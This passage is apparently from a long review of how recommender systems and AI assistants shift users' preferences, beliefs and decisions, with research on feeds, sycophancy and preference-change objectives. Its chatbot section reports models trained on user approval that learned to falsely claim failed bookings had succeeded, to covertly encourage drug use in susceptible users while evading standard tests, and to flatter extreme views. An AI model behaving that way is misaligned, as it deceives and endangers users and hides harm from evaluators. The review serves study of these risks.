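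If doing nothing scores zero, showing conspiracy theories at every step for H steps earns:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

With a horizon of one step, the system loses 100 by influencing Bob. With two steps it breaks even, with three it gains 100, and with ten it gains 800. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under the real-time objective is therefore to convert Bob at once and keep him converted.

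Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a user has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the original one after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then changing the user is optimal over a long enough period, because the system gives up reward once to make the change but gains at every later step.

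A defender of the real-time objective might say that converting Bob is right if his scores are accurate, since he ends up far more satisfied. This assumes that satisfaction adds up over time and that a point for the earlier Bob is worth the same as a point for the later one, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. The original Bob could try to protect himself by scoring the first showing much lower, in proportion to everything he stands to lose, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

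The mathematics does not show that the influence is bad, however. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same structure, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired person into becoming an energetic one, a change many people would welcome. The model represents a person's preferences at each step but cannot directly represent what the person thinks about moving from one set to another. It therefore leaves out the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin rely on, and Christman's question of whether the person would accept how the change came about.

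### Why fixing the original preferences does not solve the problem

An obvious remedy is to score every step by the preferences the user had at the start, θ₀. This gives the initial-reward objective:

U_IR = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

If Bob starts with his ordinary outlook, this objective protects him, and the system does nothing. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he likes, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he returned to his ordinary outlook, the system would do best by converting him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their more familiar example is a therapy chatbot trained on what a user called Charlie wanted in his first sessions. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought in those sessions, the chatbot may keep encouraging them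 when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Updating the preferences from time to time might not help. If engineers asked Bob again while he was a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more of the same.

This objective can also reward a system for changing preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that scores everything by this ambition will push him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, and by his new preferences each further step scores −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in each.

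### What simulated recommenders learned to do

These examples show which policy would be optimal, but not whether training would find it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this for political news. Taking up a worry the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised in 2019, they defined "user tampering" in terms of a causal path in which a recommendation can affect a user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can gain reward through this path. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if its recommendations could not change anyone's opinions.

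In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender made thirty recommendations to each user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The simulation had five types of user. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in a backlash, so that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

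The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what they liked. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although the users seldom clicked on these. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on more often because they had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and did not use the strategy on centrists because it could not shift their preferences.

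Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended sources at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned a similar reward. They find this worrying, since training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative strategy when a harmless one would have done about as well. The result also suggests that a platform could give up such a strategy and lose little. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the backlash, so their simulation shows that a standard learning method can find and use such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real readers.

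Carroll and colleagues (2022) studied whether a company could detect this kind of influence before releasing a recommender. They simulated users who tended to choose items they liked and whose preferences drifted towards whatever was convenient, given what they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those preferences.

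The researchers then pretended not to know how these users worked. They collected 10,000 histories of ten interactions each, containing only the items offered and the items chosen, as a real platform's data would. They trained a neural network on most of these histories to estimate each user's next preferences, and checked the estimates by how well they predicted the next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it pick the next set of items, used the network to simulate the user's choice, added that choice to the history and repeated these steps. The method can be used without knowing in advance how preferences change, but it assumes a known rule for how preferences produce choices.

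Predicting how preferences will change does not settle whether the change is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues therefore defined some "safe shifts", changes they were fairly willing to trust, and penalised recommenders for departing from them. One was no change from the user's initial preferences. The other was the change that would occur if the user were shown random items, which was a rough substitute for having no recommender. *Constructive Alignment* later generalised the idea by comparing the user's preferences with how they would have developed under a chosen baseline.

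The table compares three recommenders. The short-term one maximises engagement with the next choice, and the two long-term ones maximise engagement over the whole series. The reward for the penalised long-term recommender also includes how much users would have valued the same items with their initial preferences and with the preferences they would have developed from a random feed.

| Total value of the items users chose | Short-term, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, penalised |
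|---|---|---|---|
| By their preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty made that value positive but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which a company that depends on advertising would probably not accept willingly. The results were similar when they trained the recommenders on the network's simulated choices instead of on the original simulated users, with a value by initial preferences of 5.61 with the penalty and −1.24 without it.

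These users were all simulated. The researchers set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that this may not be true of every real platform. Unsurprisingly, the penalised recommender did well on the two measures it was trained on. The more useful finding is that ordinary click histories contained enough information to predict, before release, which recommender would change users' preferences most. This would be much harder with real people, because nobody can look up their preferences to check the prediction.

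### Do real systems look far enough ahead?

One objection is that deployed recommenders are mostly short-sighted. The usual design ranks items by the user's predicted response to each one and does not add up rewards over months, so it cannot discover that annoying someone today would lead to higher rewards later. Carroll and colleagues accept part of this in their 2024 paper, noting that if a kind of influence takes ten steps, a system trained over five steps cannot carry it out during training. The objection therefore counts heavily against the idea that the average feed is carrying out a long-term plan to change what its users want.

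It is less reassuring in general, partly because companies have reasons to lengthen the time horizon. By 2022, YouTube and Meta had both published work on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) argues that recommenders should optimise for long-term value, because optimising for short-term measures can exploit passing impulses.

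That criticism of short-term measures is partly right. Carroll and colleagues model clickbait, which earns a high reward at once but leaves users disillusioned and harder to please. In their model, a system that optimizes only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon mostly avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

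A system can also change people's interests without any planning. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item rose slightly with each click and fell slightly each time the user ignored it. At each step, a recommender picked five items from a pool of 100, using one of five methods. Two were standard methods that balance items that have already done well against untried ones. Under every method except random choice, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Random choice also pushed interests towards extremes, but much more slowly.

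Jiang and colleagues found that perfect knowledge of the user's current interests made the narrowing happen faster than it did under the two standard methods, so better predictions alone would not prevent it. Constant random exploration slowed it down, as did a large pool of items. Combining exploration with a pool that kept growing at a steady rate prevented it most reliably, because no item had to appear indefinitely. The narrowing depends on the assumption that seeing something increases a person's interest in it, which leads to more exposure, but people do get bored. If Leo had tired of fitness videos after a month, the loop would have stopped.

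Two later papers describe feedback loops in which users resist the system or need not change at all. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to stop their opinions drifting. Under some conditions, these users are better off with a system that adapts to their resistance, even though they consume less. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a system that underestimates someone's interest in a subject and so rarely shows it, which gives the person few chances to correct the mistake. If a temporary campaign puts the subject in the feed, the system may learn from the person's response and keep showing it afterwards. Researchers who saw only the clicks might think the campaign had created an interest that the person already had.

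### Incentives that engineers did not know were there

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) raises a further problem for the objection, because a system designed to be short-sighted may not stay that way. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive. For example, a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making its users more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the system does not act on it, and they investigated whether changing the training method could reveal it.

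In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current move, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way nearly always did. Researchers then trained many learners side by side and at intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still learned only from its immediate reward, but large groups trained this way often ended up cooperating. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier moves, so they scored well and the selection process copied them.

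The same selection process had a similar effect in a simulated news service. Predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of people using the service also changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple games but failed in the news simulation.

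Companies may run a selection process of this kind without thinking of it as training. Suppose a platform tests several versions of its recommender each quarter and keeps the one that retains the most users. Each version might optimize only for the next click, but the company is selecting for effects that take three months to appear. The simulation cannot show whether this happens in practice, but the possibility means that checking how far ahead the algorithm optimizes is not enough to rule out long-run incentives.

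### Chatbots trained on users' approval

An AI assistant can influence its own reward within a single conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

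The model learned different behaviors depending on what earned approval. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, since they could not see the error. When users asked about politics, it agreed with them more and more strongly, however extreme their views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

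The best-known result comes from conversations modelled on therapy, in which the researchers made only some users susceptible, meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful wish such as taking drugs. Even when just 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original, as one would expect if 98 per cent of users see nothing wrong.

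The obvious safeguards helped less than Williams and colleagues had expected. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when these examples formed up to three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped inventing successful bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

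The use of simulated users limits what this experiment can establish. Williams and colleagues concede that the scenario in which users considered trying something harmful was unrealistic, because those who went ahead always had a good experience. Most of the behaviour also exploited wants and weaknesses that users already had. Someone who already wanted drugs and was encouraged to take them received terrible advice, but their preferences may not have changed. The experiment is better evidence that user approval can reward manipulation than that it rewards changing what people want.

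This result weakens the objection about short horizons, because the model needed only a turn or two to manipulate users. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not noticeably increase. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve.

Companies train on real users' approval. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in the update it withdrew in April 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports training a model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction from users. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions were closely correlated (0.95). The paper warns that, used alone, the signal would mainly reward a positive tone, and recommends combining it with checks on accuracy and safety. It justifies using the signal partly because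 "Love" reactions are correlated with users staying on the service for longer. A reward for a single reply can therefore be a proxy for a long-term commercial goal, even if the system never plans beyond that reply.

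## How much do recommendation feeds change what people like, believe and do?

Simulated recommenders can learn to shift their users' preferences, but the people who write the simulations decide how those users respond. Experiments on real people show that changing a feed clearly affects what they watch and whom they follow, but changes their political attitudes slightly or not at all and affects their mood only briefly. Most of these experiments did not directly test whether people came to want different things.

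Four recent experiments provide most of the evidence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used a setting that let X users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts they follow. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension that altered feeds before they reached the user's screen. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) also used such an extension, to move hostile political posts up or down on X. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a purpose-built imitation of YouTube and varied the videos it suggested.

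| Experiment | People | Duration | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 US users of X | About seven weeks in 2023 | Algorithmic or chronological feed |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X | Six months around the 2024 US election | The platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 US users of X | Ten days in 2024, the last seven with an altered feed | More or fewer hostile political posts |
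| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 US recruits | One session, about 23 minutes on average | How one-sided the suggested videos were |

All four studies assigned people to groups at random, so a later difference between the groups was probably due to the feed. They report some effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

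### What people watch and whom they follow

About a quarter of the people in the X experiment had been using the chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues switched half of them to the algorithmic one. Seven weeks later, 11.7 per cent of those who had been switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had not. Following these accounts would change what people saw even in the chronological feed. Among the smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, the chronological feeds of those who had been switched contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

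Some of these people may always have liked such accounts, as Ana still likes folk music, and only now have come across them, so this doesn't necessarily show a new taste for conservative politics.

The YouTube experiment shows how easy it is to mistake a change in options for a change in taste. Liu and colleagues started people on a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then let them choose what to watch next from four suggestions. In the balanced version, two of the four took the same side as the previous video, and in the slanted version three did. Conservatives who got slanted suggestions chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos than conservatives who got balanced ones. People choosing at random would have shifted by about the same amount, because the slanted suggestions included fewer liberal videos. Among liberals the shift was only 6 points. A platform that saw only the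 viewing records might have concluded that its users had become more partisan.

Evidence on short video is harder to interpret. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports an audit of TikTok in which researchers ran their own accounts and found that the feed responded both to viewing behaviour and to explicit signals such as "Not Interested". The audit did not measure how users adapt to the feed.

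Older laboratory experiments came closer to measuring taste. In the early 2010s, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a system's predicted rating for a television programme or a joke, after secretly raising or lowering it. People's own ratings moved in the same direction. They had all seen the same material, so the result can't be explained by differences in what they were offered. The prediction may have changed how much they enjoyed the material, or they may have been unsure what score to give and used the prediction as a guide.

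### Political attitudes

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm showed people about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal posts and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. So the algorithm did not simply give people more of what they already followed.

People who switched to this feed moved to the right on several current issues. About 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (41 per cent against 33), and gave somewhat higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. On an index of all these attitudes, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither their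 party loyalty nor their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other) changed.

Two other experiments did change how people felt about the opposing party. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the opposing party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. After a week with far fewer of these posts, people rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment that added such posts, people rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

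The two effects are more believable because they point in opposite directions, but neither estimate is precise. The interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. It is also odd that the two groups' feelings changed by about the same amount, when one group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23 per cent more. Both effects are about two degrees, which is not much on a 100-point scale. Piccardi and colleagues equate them to about three years of the long-term change in American party hostility, but that change has been slow.

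Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test of gentler ways to rank posts. Their five alternatives included moving up posts that showed compassion or curiosity, replacing political posts with ones that both Democrats and Republicans should find valuable, and adding news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

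The imitation of YouTube had almost no effect on attitudes, although Liu and colleagues had enough participants to detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were in one of the two samples asked about the minimum wage, where slanted suggestions made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The researchers also gave people a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increasing extremity made no difference, which is evidence against the popular idea of a "rabbit hole", at least over a single session.

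Earlier experiments also produced mixed results. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change feeds on Facebook and Instagram, for example by making them chronological, removing reshared posts or showing less from like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues describe the effects on political attitudes as consistently null. Leaving Facebook altogether had more effect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, which reduced political polarisation but also left people knowing less about the news.

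### Mood

Hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were using X. Piccardi and colleagues placed short surveys in the feed and found that people who saw fewer such posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. Adding hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt, and the effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable in a survey after the experiment.

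The longer experiments found no effect on well-being either, whether people changed feeds for seven weeks or used a rearranged one for six months. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 did improve well-being slightly, but people who leave a platform also have more time for other things, so the improvement may not have come from losing the feed.

In the best-known experiment on mood, Facebook varied how many positive and negative posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012, without telling them. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in 2014. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. Such a small effect was detectable only because the sample was so large. The researchers also measured only what people wrote, and people may have matched the tone of their friends'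 posts without feeling any different.

### Time use

Ranking affects how long people spend on a platform, but the direction of the effect varies. In the seven-week X experiment, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5 percentage points less likely to cut down their use. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 on X. On the imitation of YouTube, moderates who were shown slanted suggestions watched for 7 minutes longer in one case and 5 minutes less in another.

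Stalinski reports in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* that hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced both the time people spent there and the number of advertisements they saw. Users partly replaced that time by using other platforms. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts hold attention by making people curious.

The 2018 deactivation experiment also found that people who had stayed off Facebook for a month used it less afterward than the control group did. This suggests that part of their earlier use was a habit that weakened during the break, although they may also have learned that they did not miss it much.

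### Why the results differ

In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on changed people's political attitudes, but switching it off did not change them back. About three times as many people were in the part of the experiment that tested switching off, so the lack of an effect there is unlikely to be due to too small a sample. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to, and so still see much of the same material in a chronological feed. This could also explain why the attitudes of Meta's users did not change in 2020, since most of them had already spent years with a ranked feed.

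If this explanation is right, comparing regular users with people who have just left the algorithm will underestimate its influence, and turning the algorithm off will not return users to where they would have been without it. But the result may instead reflect what kind of people had chosen the chronological feed. They were older and better educated than the rest, and although those differences did not account for the result, Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as a desire for control.

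Short exposure is a common explanation for weak effects, and a fair criticism of a 23-minute session. Liu and colleagues reply that the typical persuasion experiment in their journal showed people its material for under two minutes, and many of those experiments found effects. Their own experiment could also detect persuasion, since moderates' attitudes depended slightly on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. Still, a feed might influence people through repetition over time, unlike a single video. The six-month experiment did not find larger effects than the one-week experiment, but the two tested different changes, so comparing them does not settle whether longer exposure has larger effects.

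Some attitudes are harder to change than others. Party loyalty tends to be stable, while many people's opinions about a criminal investigation are recent. Research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* suggests that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. So a feed may have more influence over which new musicians someone likes than over their views on gun control. Most of the large experiments have been about politics, where change may have been least likely.

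Finally, an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people leaves everyone else's nearly the same. Stalinski found that people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote fewer, which would have made their friends' feeds a little less toxic too. If some of those friends are in the control group, the difference between the groups shrinks. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that the people who supply posts learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everybody. An experiment on individual users cannot measure this change, because both groups see posts from the same supply. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have a larger effect if a whole platform adopts them, but nobody has tested that prediction.

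### Does engagement show what people prefer?

Platforms often treat engagement as evidence that a feed is good for its users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes this as the usual way of evaluating recommenders, with clicks taken as the truth about whether people are satisfied. This assumes that people click on what they prefer, that the preferences behind their clicks are the ones that matter for their welfare, and that satisfying those preferences makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that research on recommenders lacks a coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are connected, and that it relies on old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

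X is an example of how the first step can fail. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, August 2026) and *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (凤凰网, 2026) describe research into why people argue so much in replies on X. Researchers from Stanford and elsewhere collected the feeds of 715 US users and surveyed their basic values. They found that the algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with those values. Such posts could make people angry enough to reply, and the algorithm learned from the replies to show them more. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had since adjusted the algorithm and cut such material by an order of magnitude.

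An angry reply is a choice, but it is poor evidence that the person wanted to see the post, because it does not show whether they enjoyed the argument or regretted it. A defender of engagement could argue that some people enjoy arguing, or think they ought to know what their opponents believe. The defender may be right, and a survey of general values does not reveal what people want from a feed, but a platform cannot learn this from angry replies either.

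People's stated preferences about feeds do not match what they use, either. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 per cent to 26. In the X experiment, 76 per cent of participants were using the algorithmic feed when they joined the study. These were different groups of people, though, and the algorithmic feed was X's default, so many participants may never have chosen it. The heaviest social media users in the YouGov poll preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44 per cent to 38. A single poll cannot show whether liking algorithmic feeds leads people to use social media more or heavy use leads them to like those feeds.

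Clicks are some evidence of people's preferences, and choices sometimes show what people want better than their written statements do. Engagement is good evidence of what will hold someone's attention next, but much weaker evidence of what they would endorse on reflection. Stray and colleagues found signs that the two can differ. Their rankings increased the time people spent on X, but across the three platforms people reported slightly worse experiences.

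### What a preference shift would look like in the data

To show that a feed had caused a preference shift, researchers would need to do more than compare what people clicked on before and after:

1. Before changing anything, they would record what people like and what they would like to like.
2. They would assign people to different feeds at random.
3. After the altered feeds had ended, they would offer both groups the same options, with the same information, somewhere outside the platform.
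4. They would repeat this weeks later to see whether any difference had lasted.
5. They would show people how their feeds and choices had changed together, and ask whether they accepted the result.

Suppose Leo had been in such an experiment. A month after the fitness videos stopped, everyone in it, both those who had received the videos and those who hadn't, would choose between an evening at the gym and an evening with the choir. If those who had received the videos still chose the gym more often, and not just because they knew more about it, the feed would probably have changed what they wanted. Leo's reaction to the log would then help answer Christman's question.

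None of the four recent experiments reports doing all this. Gauthier and colleagues measured attitudes at the end of the seven weeks, before people spent any time away from their assigned feeds. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people a day after their experiment ended, and Liu and colleagues did so immediately after the videos. The 2018 deactivation study came closer because it followed people after they were free to return, but it tested Facebook as a whole, not how it ranks posts.

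Measuring preferences can also alter them. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether the researchers asked them to choose, rate or price the same options. Asking both groups identical questions would deal with much of this problem, but asking people what preferences they would like to have might make them more resistant to a feed.

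Access to platforms is a more practical obstacle. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that independent researchers remain severely constrained in running experiments on platforms. Browser extensions only partly solve this, and the one Stray and colleagues used could not change what people saw in mobile apps. Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose using open networks such as Bluesky, where researchers can change the recommendation system for real users without the company's help.

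## How do AI assistants affect people's judgements, decisions and skills?

Conversations with AI assistants are private, so usually only the companies that run the assistants can study them on a large scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, found that conversations with a severe potential to undermine people's control over their own beliefs and actions were rare, but that people tended to like conversations with this potential more than other conversations.

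### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or, if they are short of time, it might draft a public comment that misstates their position.

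The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. The potential exists because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interests.

A small language model first removed conversations that carried almost no risk, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion counted as severe potential for reality distortion. For value judgements, the potential was severe if users systematically handed over their moral judgement, and for actions, if they handed over many decisions in different parts of their lives. If the potential was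 at least moderate, the model also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it occurred, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

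At the first of these rates, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also varied by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development made up about 40 per cent of all use.

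The assistant seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed emphatically with what users already suspected, for example that relatives were spying on them. Users also asked it whether a partner was manipulative, or had it decide what they should say to a love interest and how many hours to wait before replying. Some users who sent messages it had written regretted doing so and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

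These rates are rough. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale random guesses would do so at least half the time. They also saw only one conversation at a time, so they would miss anyone who regretted a message later and never told Claude, and the figures for actual harm are probably too low. But someone may also regret a message only because it failed, even if it expressed exactly what they felt. The study also has no human comparison. People ask their friends "am I wrong?" too, and nobody knows how often the friends' answers would count as severe.

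### Agreement that people like

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was much lower when users showed signs of having acted against their values. But it was again above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false.

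This matters because companies can use such ratings in training, as OpenAI's withdrawn update shows. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer and is used to score an assistant's answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the rest. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, therefore neither reduced the problem nor worsened it as raw ratings might.

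Ratings cannot show how the same person would have responded to a less agreeable answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 participants, which randomly varied whether people received sycophantic replies about a conflict. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with the model. The paper also compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

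In experiments, participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Some participants may have been in the right, and the less agreeable replies could have caused part of the difference by making people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

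Other evidence suggests that people do act on an assistant's advice. In *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three-quarters later reported following its advice, though they were no better off in the long run than people who had chatted with it about something less personal.

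### Suggestions while writing

An assistant can also influence people who have not asked for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to suggest continuations favouring one side. The posts of those who used the assistant leaned towards the favoured side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

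Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later examined whether the suggestions changed people's attitudes simply because they contained good arguments. In two experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and the information in the suggestions did not fully explain the change. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had affected them. Warning them about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, did not reduce the effect.

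Writing may matter because it turns a suggestion into something the person has said. Someone who accepts half a sentence has to finish it and think of reasons that fit. Franklin and colleagues described a similar process, in which people come to like what they do. But the surveys came soon after the writing, so the experiments cannot show whether the new attitudes lasted. The results are also a poor guide to how often ordinary assistants change people's attitudes, because the researchers deliberately made theirs one-sided.

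Ana's assistant drafts most of her messages. Its effect on her opinions would depend heavily on the topic. A suggested closing line in a note about a meeting doesn't change what she thinks. But if she asked for help writing to her local council about burglary, she might finish the letter with a firmer view of policing than she started with, and think she had only put her existing view into words.

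### Experts who adopt an agent's choices

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent, an assistant that carries out long tasks largely by itself. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that they do, while the agent writes the code and runs the numbers. The study involved 50 people with experience of causal inference, the statistical methods for estimating what effect something has had.

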